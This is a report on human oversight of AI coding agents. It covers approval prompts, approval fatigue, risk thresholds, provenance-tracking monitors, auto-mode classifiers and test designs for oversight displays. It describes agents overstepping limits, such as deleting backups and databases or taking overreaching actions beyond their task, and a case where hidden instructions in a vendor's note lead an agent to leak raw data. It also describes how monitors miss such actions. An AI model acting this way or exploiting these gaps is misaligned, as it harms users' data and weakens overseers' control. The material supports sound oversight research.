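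The top level doesn't need a siren because the agent is already waiting, so a slow response only leaves it idle for longer. The scheme can reserve six pairs of notes, with an urgency of about 76, for a dangerous command that is already running and that the engineer might still interrupt. This is far more urgent than a paused deletion, even if both affect the same folder.

At 200 actions a day, the engineer would hear the short sound about nine times and the longer one about once. With 50 agents taking 1,000 actions an hour between them, the short sound would play every 80 seconds, and the engineer would soon mute it. With that many agents, only the few highest scores should trigger a sound. Even with one agent, several attempts at the same deletion should trigger only one sound.

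In this scheme, 26 of every 100 dangerous actions score between the middle and high thresholds. The agent doesn't pause for these, so a deletion could finish before the engineer reacts to the sound. Setting separate thresholds for the hold and the sound would fix this. The software could hold every irreversible command that scores above the middle threshold, but play only the short sound, or none, until the score passes the high one. The agent would wait more often, but the engineer wouldn't hear a more urgent alarm each time.

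## Showing risk when an agent asks for approval

When a coding agent pauses before a dangerous command, it usually shows the engineer an approval prompt. The prompt displays the command and lets the engineer allow it once, allow that kind of command from now on, or deny it. The prompt comes from the harness, the program that runs the commands a language model writes. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that fixed rules determine when the prompt appears. The rules are based on where a file is, what text a command contains, and whether the command has to leave a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also operate a computer's apps, and OpenAI sends its requests for app access straight to the user.

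Such a prompt is a binary alarm that isn't based on a risk estimate, and it looks the same for a routine test as for the deletion of a database. A rule that requires approval for every shell command flags safe and dangerous commands alike, so it doesn't distinguish between them. On the company server, where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, requiring approval for every action would produce 200 prompts a day, with one for a dangerous action every five days.

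### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. If they denied exactly the commands that deserved it, 3% of these alarms would be true, well below the 10% that was the lowest share in the chemical plant experiments. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they do object when they have something readable in front of them. (People also reject plans for reasons that have nothing to do with danger.)

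Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. This decline, called approval fatigue, resembles the cry-wolf effect.

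The low overall rate may partly reflect the setting. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a deletion wouldn't have harmed them, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it sells. The setting doesn't explain the decline as easily, because the environment was the same throughout. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from those who didn't.

Reports of real damage also support this. Problems with user review contributed to the misuse in 105 of the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking, often through a setting that people call "YOLO mode". In 31, including six of those 80, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The reports don't establish that fatigue led all 80 users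 to switch the prompts off, since some may have wanted faster work.

Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make developers review an agent's actions more closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, compared with 43% among those who didn't. After adjustment for how often and how long developers had used agents and how the survey recruited them, the odds were 2.76 times as high for those who knew (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78).

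The survey doesn't show that hearing about accidents makes people careless. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, and the adjustment may not fully account for this. The answers are also self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without reading it closely can be sensible. Still, the survey casts doubt on the hope that warning developers about incidents will be enough to make them read the prompts.

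Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact changes to a file, less often approved destructive commands or access to secrets without reviewing them closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Fatigue also distorts what the software learns from its users. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A monitor that lowered its risk estimate each time an engineer clicked "allow" would assign the lowest risk to the commands the engineer had stopped reading.

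### Danger that builds up over permitted steps

Overseers who read each prompt carefully still wouldn't catch every danger. Suppose the agent on the company server takes four steps. Its usual instructions allow it to delete temporary files, old logs and build output, but not backups.

| Step | Seen alone | Copies of the backup left |
|---|---|---|
| Copies "db_old" to a temporary folder on a second disk | Nothing is lost | 2 |
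| Renames "db_old" to "build_old" | One command reverses it | 2 |
| Deletes "build_old" | Old build output, so permitted | 1 |
| Empties the temporary folder | Temporary files, so permitted | 0 |

An agent could do this without intending any harm. It may have made the copy as a precaution, renamed the folder because the contents looked like build output, and emptied the temporary folder as the last item on its list. The command that deletes the backup no longer contains "db_old".

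A monitor that scores one command at a time might give each of these four commands a risk of 1%. Averaging the scores gives 1% and adding them gives 4%. Both are far too low, because the danger comes from the commands' combined effect on the same data. CURA accumulates scores over a whole run, but those scores measure signs that the agent is struggling, and this agent is working smoothly.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure. In its example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use the email tool, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending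 it would break the user's instruction.

A monitor can catch such cases if it records where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a tracker that gives a new file the history of every file that went into it. On the company server, "build_old" and the temporary copy would both still count as the backup. When part of the history is missing, the monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe. A display should also show "unknown" separately, because showing a gap in the record as green would suggest that the action is safe.

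The monitor relies heavily on its memory of earlier steps. In a test on 80 actions that were forbidden only because of such steps, the full monitor raised an alert for 69. It caught 48 without the links between files, and only 16 without any memory of earlier steps. The 80 cases are scripted variants of 16 situations, so they are less varied than 80 separate situations would be. The monitor also depends on a complete record of the agent's work, and caught only 51 when the researchers removed part of it.

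### Showing how close the agent is

A monitor that tracks the data can also show how close the agent is to destroying it. There is little direct evidence on how people use such displays, but the four steps show what the displays could and couldn't convey.

The most literal display counts the steps left before the backup is lost. The count is one before the agent starts, rises to two when the agent makes the copy, and returns to one when it deletes "build_old". The display therefore shows "1" both on an untouched server and just before the last copy is deleted. The count is also less reassuring than it looks, because a single command can delete two folders. "Copies left: 1 of 2" would be clearer because it refers to what the engineer wants to keep and shows that one copy is already gone.

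A second kind of display shows how much of a limit the agent has used. The engineer could let the agent delete up to 20 GB without review and see a bar that reads "14 of 20 GB". This number is a count rather than an estimate, so it needs no calibration, and it lets the engineer see when many small deletions add up to a lot. But the bar only measures size, so deleting a 2 GB customer database would barely move it.

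Limits can also apply to the agent's conduct. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks commands in place of the user, but the software goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic's full check wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, so an agent doing only safe work would take about 5,000 actions on average to reach 20 blocks. An agent with 12 blocks in an afternoon is either doing unusual work or repeatedly trying something it shouldn't. A counter reading "12 of 20 blocks" would let an overseer investigate before the agent reaches the limit.

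The third kind shows what can't be undone. Zhong and colleagues examined reports of file damage. Where they could tell how recovery went, 31% of cases were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort, and the rest involved permanent loss. An approval prompt could use the same three levels: "undo with one command", "restore from last night's copy, about two hours" and "cannot be undone". Salerno and colleagues also recommend making reversibility clearer. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, 59% of the 175 usable answers mentioned limits on the agent, a clearer view of its actions, or ways to undo them.

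Besides labelling effects, software can make more of them reversible. YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The user reviews the net result of the session instead of every command. The four steps above look harmless, but the review would reduce them to one line listing "db_old" as deleted, whatever the agent had called it in between. That deletion plainly breaks the engineer's rule. The temporary copy would not appear, since the agent both made and removed it.

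Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage themselves in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less.

Staging has two drawbacks on the company server. A deletion frees no space until the engineer accepts it, which is awkward when the disk is nearly full. Staging also covers only files. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the database through the cloud provider, and a file system can't intercept that kind of deletion. Staging also can't take back a password that the agent has read and sent, so the software still has to ask for approval before actions like these.

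### Four prompts, two with the same facts

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content and arrangement of a prompt matter. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, acted as reviewers for an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each made 12 decisions, six on requests that broke the user's rules and six on legitimate ones, which gave 960 decisions in all. Each reviewer used one of four interfaces:

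- the conventional prompt, with a short description of the action
- the detailed prompt, which added the exact tool, file and recipient
- the log, which added the user's original instructions and every earlier event in order of time
- the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result of the action

The ledger quoted the user's restriction at the top. Just above the buttons, it stated the combined effect of the request and the earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. It highlighted the events behind that statement so the reviewer could open them, but it didn't indicate whether the action broke the rules.

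| | Conventional | Detailed | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | 66 (55%) | 52 (43%) | 39 (33%) | 29 (24%) |
| Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | 110 (92%) | 108 (90%) | 105 (88%) | 103 (86%) |
| Correct decisions | 68% | 73% | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers about what was happening | 57% | 68% | 77% | 82% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
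| Workload score, higher is worse | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Error in stated confidence (Brier score) | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. A perfect score is 0, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25.

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The log led to 27 fewer unsafe approvals than the conventional prompt, and the ledger, which rearranged the same facts, led to ten fewer than the log. After statistical adjustment, the ledger's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it, so the ledger may be no better than the log at preventing unsafe approvals.

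The ledger did cut the median decision time by about five seconds, though the interval only just excluded zero. The two interfaces were about equally tiring, and both were much more tiring than the conventional prompt. Organising the evidence apparently saves people some of the work of connecting it, but they still have to read it.

Reviewers also refused more legitimate requests as the prompts became more detailed, so they may have become stricter, but the totals suggest that they also got better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones. If refusing an unsafe request counts as a hit and refusing a legitimate one as a false alarm, d′, which measures this ability, rises from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the ledger. These values pool 20 people per interface, so the increase from the log to the ledger is as uncertain as the difference in approvals.

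The ledger did not help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to describe such a chain. The four steps on the company server are also a chain, so the ledger may need a small diagram of where the copies went.

The study was exploratory, and half of its requests were unsafe, which kept reviewers alert. With the conventional prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks and dangers differed, but reviewers who only have to judge requests, and who see unsafe ones this often, are much better placed to catch them than developers who want to get on with their work.

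A prompt for the agent's third step, built on the same principles, might contain:

- *Your instruction:* delete temporary files, old logs and build output, but not backups
- *Command:* delete the folder "build_old"
- *Effect:* removes the folder that was called "db_old" until 14:02; the only other copy is in the temporary folder
- *Afterwards:* one of two copies left; this deletion cannot be undone
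- *Risk:* about one in nine commands with a score like this have been dangerous

The experiment didn't test the last line, since none of its four interfaces showed a risk estimate. The estimate might help the engineer decide which prompts to read carefully, but it might also lead a hurried engineer to approve eight out of nine without reading them.

### Asking only when the risk is high

Prompts this detailed would take too long to read for every action. At 33 seconds each, 200 a day would take the engineer nearly two hours. *Risk-adapted prompting* reduces this time by letting actions below a risk threshold run without approval and asking only about those above it.

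In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants decided on all 18. Others saw only ten that a model had selected, including all seven overreaching ones, which raised the share of prompts that concerned overreach from 39% to 70%. A third arrangement applied rules that participants had written in advance. Salerno and colleagues report that the study had 113 participants, that these rules blocked less overreach than either of the other arrangements, and that people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at run time. Selecting prompts well therefore doesn't guarantee that people will reject overreaching actions.

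*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 agent systems in use as of April 2026, 15 of which asked for approval while the agent worked. They call risk-adaptive screening the only principled remedy for fatigue and report that no production system had adopted it.

Anthropic's account of auto mode seems to conflict with that zero. Claude Code requires no check for tools that can only read or search, or for edits inside the project folder, which the user can reverse. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go through a two-stage check. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. The review's three authors also worked on *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), which discusses auto mode as an existing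 product.

The review is right in a narrower sense, because auto mode adapts to risk but usually doesn't prompt the user. When the model flags a command, the software blocks it and tells the agent to look for a safer way. The user finds out if the agent asks or if the number of blocks reaches the limit. The user doesn't see a graded estimate either, because the outcome is "allow" or "block".

OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent decides whether to approve commands that would leave the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this agent can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorised. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the second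 agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. The company released the system in April 2026, the month the review's survey ended. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for Claude Code on most of its individual and team plans, so screening by risk is now widely used, whether or not it was in the spring.

The argument for it depends on reviewers' attention. The table applies the refusal rates of Anthropic's testers to the company server, using 17% for the first 50 prompts each day and 5% for the rest. The monitor and its thresholds are the same as before.

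| Arrangement | Prompts a day | Prompts that are true | Dangerous actions stopped, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about every action | 200 | 0.1% | 8 |
| Asks above the middle threshold | 10 | 1.8% | 15 |
| Asks above the high threshold | 1 | 11% | 11 |
| Blocks above the middle threshold | 0 | n/a | 90 |

Asking a twentieth as often stops nearly twice as many dangerous actions, even though the engineer never sees ten of the 100. The high threshold would probably do better in practice than it does in the table, because people respond more often to alarms when a larger share of them are real. If its prompts led the engineer to refuse a quarter of the dangerous commands, it would stop more of them than the middle threshold.

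The last row shows why Anthropic blocks instead of asking. In its study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People refused only six of the rest, so adding their judgement would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Blocking is practical because a wrong block usually leads only to another attempt. There would be about ten wrong blocks a day on the company server.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval.

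### What stays below the threshold

The weakness of risk-adapted prompting is that nobody sees the actions wrongly estimated to be safe. An engineer can notice that a prompt is bad, but gets no prompt at all if the monitor scores the deletion of "db_old" just below the threshold.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite their history. A single verdict hides this kind of error. Separate estimates of how dangerous the command is and how clearly the user authorised it would show an overseer when a command is dangerous and the authorisation is weak, and the software could ask about exactly those cases.

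The rate of such errors depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's full check missed 17% of 52 real cases, while Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in a stress test on deliberately ambiguous requests.

Screening also removes some of the evidence that could reveal its errors. Anthropic collected its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards, and fewer prompts mean fewer refusals. Checking a random sample of the actions that ran without a prompt would do little to replace that evidence. On the company server, ten of the 94,915 actions below the middle threshold are dangerous. Reading 1% of the 94,915 at 33 seconds each would take almost nine hours, with about one chance in ten of finding any dangerous action. A record of completed actions and their effects would be more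 useful, because a missing folder is easier to find than a misjudged command. However, only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues kept logs of agent actions or audited them.

Li and colleagues object that a language model's judgement is opaque and can change from one run to the next. Their system, ConLeash, prompts the user when an action crosses a boundary the user has agreed to. The boundary covers where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does to it. A user who lets an agent search one project folder gets no more prompts for that folder, but gets one if the agent tries to search the home directory. ConLeash also tracks sensitive data through steps such as compression.

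In 50 recorded agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried it preferred it to ordinary permission prompts, though their preference doesn't measure how well they judged requests. A boundary is easier to inspect than a score, and the engineer can see in advance what will trigger a question. But a boundary depends on accurate labels. If nobody has marked "db_old" as a backup, deleting it may not count as a crossing.

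A team can combine the two and also require approval for some actions regardless of the estimate. Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. On the company server, the software could hold every irreversible action for approval, however low its score. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its own traffic, the engineer would get one or two such prompts a day.

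## Testing a display before relying on it

A team that has chosen a display for the company server still doesn't know whether it will help engineers stop more bad deletions. Most of the evidence comes from people doing other jobs, and some results changed when the task did. So the team has to test the display with its own monitor, its own agent and the people who will use it.

### What to measure

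The main result should be what the monitor and the person achieve together. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous actions protects nothing if engineers dismiss its alerts. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar where one group proposed comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. The group also wanted to measure how well overseers detect problems, how quickly they resolve them and how much mental effort this takes. On the company server, the measures could be:

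| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Misses | Dangerous actions that went ahead, whether the monitor stayed silent or the engineer dismissed the alert |
| Needless stops | Safe actions that the engineer blocked |
| Response time | Share of dangerous actions that the engineer stopped in time |
| Other work | Tasks finished, and mistakes in them |
| Response to errors | How often the engineer follows the monitor when it is right, and how often when it is wrong |

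An average response time can hide the slow responses that do the damage. Even with Kunze's light strip, response times varied widely.

Speed and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. In Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett's *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, people quickly judged whether a bar was long or short. Some displays coloured the bar to show an automated aid's verdict, and some added a line marking the best cutoff. Both made people better at telling the bars apart, but once the analysis took speed into account, people worked less efficiently with the automated aid than without it.

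The last measure in the table matters because overall accuracy can hide blind agreement. Suppose the monitor is right in 90% of the cases that engineers review. With one display, they follow 90% of its correct readings and 85% of its wrong ones. With another, they follow 85% of the correct readings and 50% of the wrong ones. The first display leads to slightly more correct decisions (82.5% against 81.5%), but engineers catch only 15% of the monitor's errors with it, compared with 50% with the second. If missing one of those errors can mean losing a database, the second display is much better.

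Trust ratings can't replace these measures, because they didn't track how well people did in the chemical plant or the driving studies. Preference is a weak guide too, since people may prefer whichever display interrupts them least. Both are still worth recording, because engineers will probably mute a display they dislike.

### Four displays, one monitor

Comparing a new gauge only with no display is too easy a test, because almost any alarm might pass it. The test should also include two binary alarms, one of them set to the stricter threshold that did so well in the chemical plant.

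| Compare the gauge with | To find out whether |
|---|---|
| The agent's record and no display | The gauge helps at all |
| A binary alarm at the usual threshold | It works better than an ordinary alarm |
| A binary alarm at a stricter threshold | The benefit comes from the grading or just from a better threshold |

The team could run the test like this:

1. Decide in advance how much worse a missed deletion is than a needless stop, and how large a benefit would justify the gauge.
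2. Set up a copy of the server, so that nobody loses real data in the group without a display.
3. Run the same monitor for everyone and record its scores, even where engineers can't see them.
4. Assign each engineer to one display at random.
5. Give everyone the same other work, because people with nothing else to do will catch more with any display.
6. Include actions that the monitor scores wrongly in both directions.
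7. Continue for several weeks, then take the display away from some engineers.

Giving each engineer only one display requires more people than letting everyone try all four, but it prevents the order of the displays from affecting the results. Kneeland and colleagues unexpectedly found that performance with each display depended strongly on when people encountered it. Someone who starts with a strict alarm may keep the habit of obeying it when switching to the gauge, which would make the two harder to compare.

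The test must include some wrong scores because, if the monitor were always right, an engineer could get a perfect result by obeying it without reading anything. In one case, the agent could confidently describe a real backup as test data, leading the monitor to give it a low score. In another, an empty folder called "backup" could get a high score. These errors should be about as common as they are in the monitor's own record, because too many would teach engineers to distrust it more than they should. If the monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, two of every 20 dangerous actions in the test should score below the threshold.

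For a fifth comparison, which needs no extra people, the team can use the recorded scores to calculate what would have happened if the software had blocked every action above the threshold. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, people's judgement would have added almost nothing to such blocking. If the engineers' judgement adds as little on the server, the team should work on improving the monitor instead of the gauge.

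### Letting habits form

An afternoon's test measures how people respond to a new display. After a month, they may follow it without thinking, ignore it, or know when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision aids and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects that a trial can estimate, and the invented results below, from the fourth week of a test, show how to calculate them.

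| Engineer's experience of the display | Dangerous actions stopped in week 4 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 50% |
| Got it at the start of week 4 | 70% |
| Had it for all four weeks | 60% |
| Had it for three weeks, then lost it | 45% |

The *immediate effect* is the difference between new users and people who never had the display, here a gain of 20 percentage points. The *habituation effect* is the difference between long-term users and new ones, here a loss of ten points. These add up to the *global effect*, the ten-point gain that remains after four weeks. The *skilling effect* is the difference between people who have just lost the display and those who never had it. Here it is a loss of five points, so engineers who had relied on the gauge would do worse during an outage than if they had never used it.

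Given these figures, the display would be worth keeping, but its fading benefit would need a remedy. The benefit could be fading because engineers have begun to agree with every reading or to ignore them all, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. Regular training might help, and so might showing the estimate only where it is most useful. If a display instead does harm at first and helps later, engineers should practise with it before they supervise a real agent.

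Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design to estimate all four effects. Some people always have the display, some never do, some get it partway through and some lose it partway through. In a four-week test that allows a change at the start of weeks two, three and four, this gives eight different schedules. The test would need at least eight engineers, and with only one per schedule the results would be very rough. A small team could first compare the four displays in simple parallel groups, then use the more demanding design only for the one that performs best.

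It is tempting to save people by showing each engineer the display on a random half of the actions. Wang and Baiocchi show why this can mislead. In their simplest model of growing over-reliance, the strength of the habit, S, changes with every decision:

$$S_t = \rho\,S_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,Z_{t-1}$$

Z is 1 if the person saw the aid's advice on the previous decision and 0 if not, and ρ sets how slowly the habit changes. S climbs towards 1 for someone who always sees the advice and hovers around 0.5 for someone who sees it half the time. If the full habit makes engineers follow an extra 20% of the monitor's readings, right or wrong, the trial would show an increase of only about 10%.

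The model is deliberately simple, and the paper covers only aids that recommend a single decision and don't change during the trial. That excludes a continuous gauge, although Wang and Baiocchi expect the same concepts to apply more widely. The engineers' team should at least leave the monitor unchanged during the test, because otherwise the team can't tell a change in the engineers from a change in the scores.

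### When danger is rare

In many of the alarm experiments, about 30% of cases were dangerous, and in the experiment with 80 volunteer reviewers, half were. On the company server, one case in 1,000 is dangerous, or about one every five days. Kneeland and colleagues cite research showing that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and are less willing to call something a target. A display that works well in the laboratory may therefore do worse on the server, where engineers have good reason to expect nothing is wrong.

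Waiting for real dangers would take far too long. The team would need about 96 dangerous actions per display to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share that engineers stop. At one dangerous action every five days, that is 480 working days of supervision per display, or 1,920 for all four. Needless stops are much easier to measure, because each engineer sees almost 200 safe actions a day.

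The alternative is for the team to plant test cases in the agent's work. These are dangerous actions that the software will never carry out. But planting them makes dangerous actions more common, so each alert is more likely to be true. The table assumes that planted actions get the same scores as real ones and counts an alert for either as true.

| Planted cases | Actions that are dangerous | Alerts that are true | Planted cases per engineer in 20 working days |
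|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0 |
| One every five days | 0.2% | 3.5% | 4 |
| One a day | 0.6% | 10% | 20 |
| Five a day | 2.5% | 32% | 100 |
| Enough for a laboratory rate | 30% | 89% | about 1,700 |

One planted case a day gives the team useful data within a month. But it makes alerts more than five times as likely to be true, so the engineers would probably pay more attention during the test than afterwards.

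Anthropic avoided this problem by showing each tester only one planted command, but it needed more than 1,000 testers. A team of ten would get only ten answers this way, so it could instead plant one case a day for half of its engineers and one every five days for the rest. If the first group stops 80% of the planted cases and the second stops 60%, engineers would probably stop less than 60% of real cases if none were planted.

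The team could also keep planting cases after the test, so that the engineers continue to work under the conditions that were tested. But at one a day, five of every six dangerous actions would be planted, and an engineer might start to treat a red alert as a drill. The planted cases therefore have to look like the agent's usual work, and the engineer has to respond to them the same way as to real ones.

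### Article 14 of the AI Act

European law may require some companies to show that their oversight works. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively while it is in use. The article concerns in particular the risks that remain after the AI Act's other safeguards, which include risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

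The article lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The right-hand column below describes a display test that could provide evidence for each, but the Act doesn't prescribe these tests.

| What overseers must be able to do | Possible evidence from a test |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems | They can name the failures the monitor tends to miss, and they catch planted ones |
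| Stay aware that they may rely on it too much | They follow wrong readings less often than right ones |
| Interpret its output correctly | They can explain what "15%" refers to |
| Decide not to use its output, or override it | They overrule it when their own check contradicts it |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | They halt the agent in time, and the halt leaves no half-moved database |

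The second row is harder to satisfy than it looks, because an engineer can understand over-reliance and still approve whatever the gauge shows in green. A quiz on over-reliance would not show whether the engineer avoids it.

Article 14 requires "appropriate human-machine interface tools" and mentions a stop button "or a similar procedure", but it doesn't prescribe a gauge, percentage, colour or number of warning levels. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A binary alarm could therefore satisfy the article if it lets people oversee the system effectively, and a sophisticated gauge might not if everyone misreads it.

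These rules don't apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. An agent that clears disks at an ordinary company would probably not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants could.

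### Who sets the thresholds

A display can do well in a test and still fail in use if nobody knows what they must do when an alert turns amber. Gaube and colleagues' framework divides oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer watch individual outputs, those in the systemic layer look for patterns and repair the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. For each layer, the organisation fills in a template stating who may halt the system, which thresholds apply, when to pass a problem on and what interventions are available. When the researchers filled it in for an AI system that scores job applicants, they noticed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

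The template leaves it to the organisation to choose the thresholds and the person who sets them. Developers who expect blame for every missed danger have a reason to set thresholds too low, as Zirk and colleagues warned. An engineer tired of false alarms has a reason to set them too high. The decision should therefore rest with someone who answers for both lost data and lost time, and who has seen the test results. On the company server, the duties could look like this:

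| Display | Engineer on shift | Team that maintains the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Any level | May pause the agent or deny a command without asking anyone | Sets the thresholds and records every change |
| Amber | Reads the record within an hour | Checks whether amber alerts are still true as often as the display states |
| Red | Allows or denies the waiting command | Reviews every red command that the engineer allowed |
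| No reading | Keeps irreversible commands on hold | Repairs the monitor |

A compliance officer could check these records and order a new test when the agent or the monitor changes.

Written duties may not be enough, because the screen also shapes what people think their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 student answers. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything themselves, which they later called inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

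The participants then designed better screens on paper. They wanted clear responsibilities and ways to sort or group the answers, and three of the four groups asked for confidence scores. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it encouraged them to judge every one. Leaving it out suits grading, which can wait, but an engineer needs such a button for a deletion that is about to run.

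Faas and colleagues didn't test whether the new screens helped anyone find more errors. One participant wanted to "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in", but sorting this way would put high-confidence mistakes at the bottom of the list. A team that sorts its alerts like this should plant some high-confidence mistakes in its test and count how many the engineers reach.
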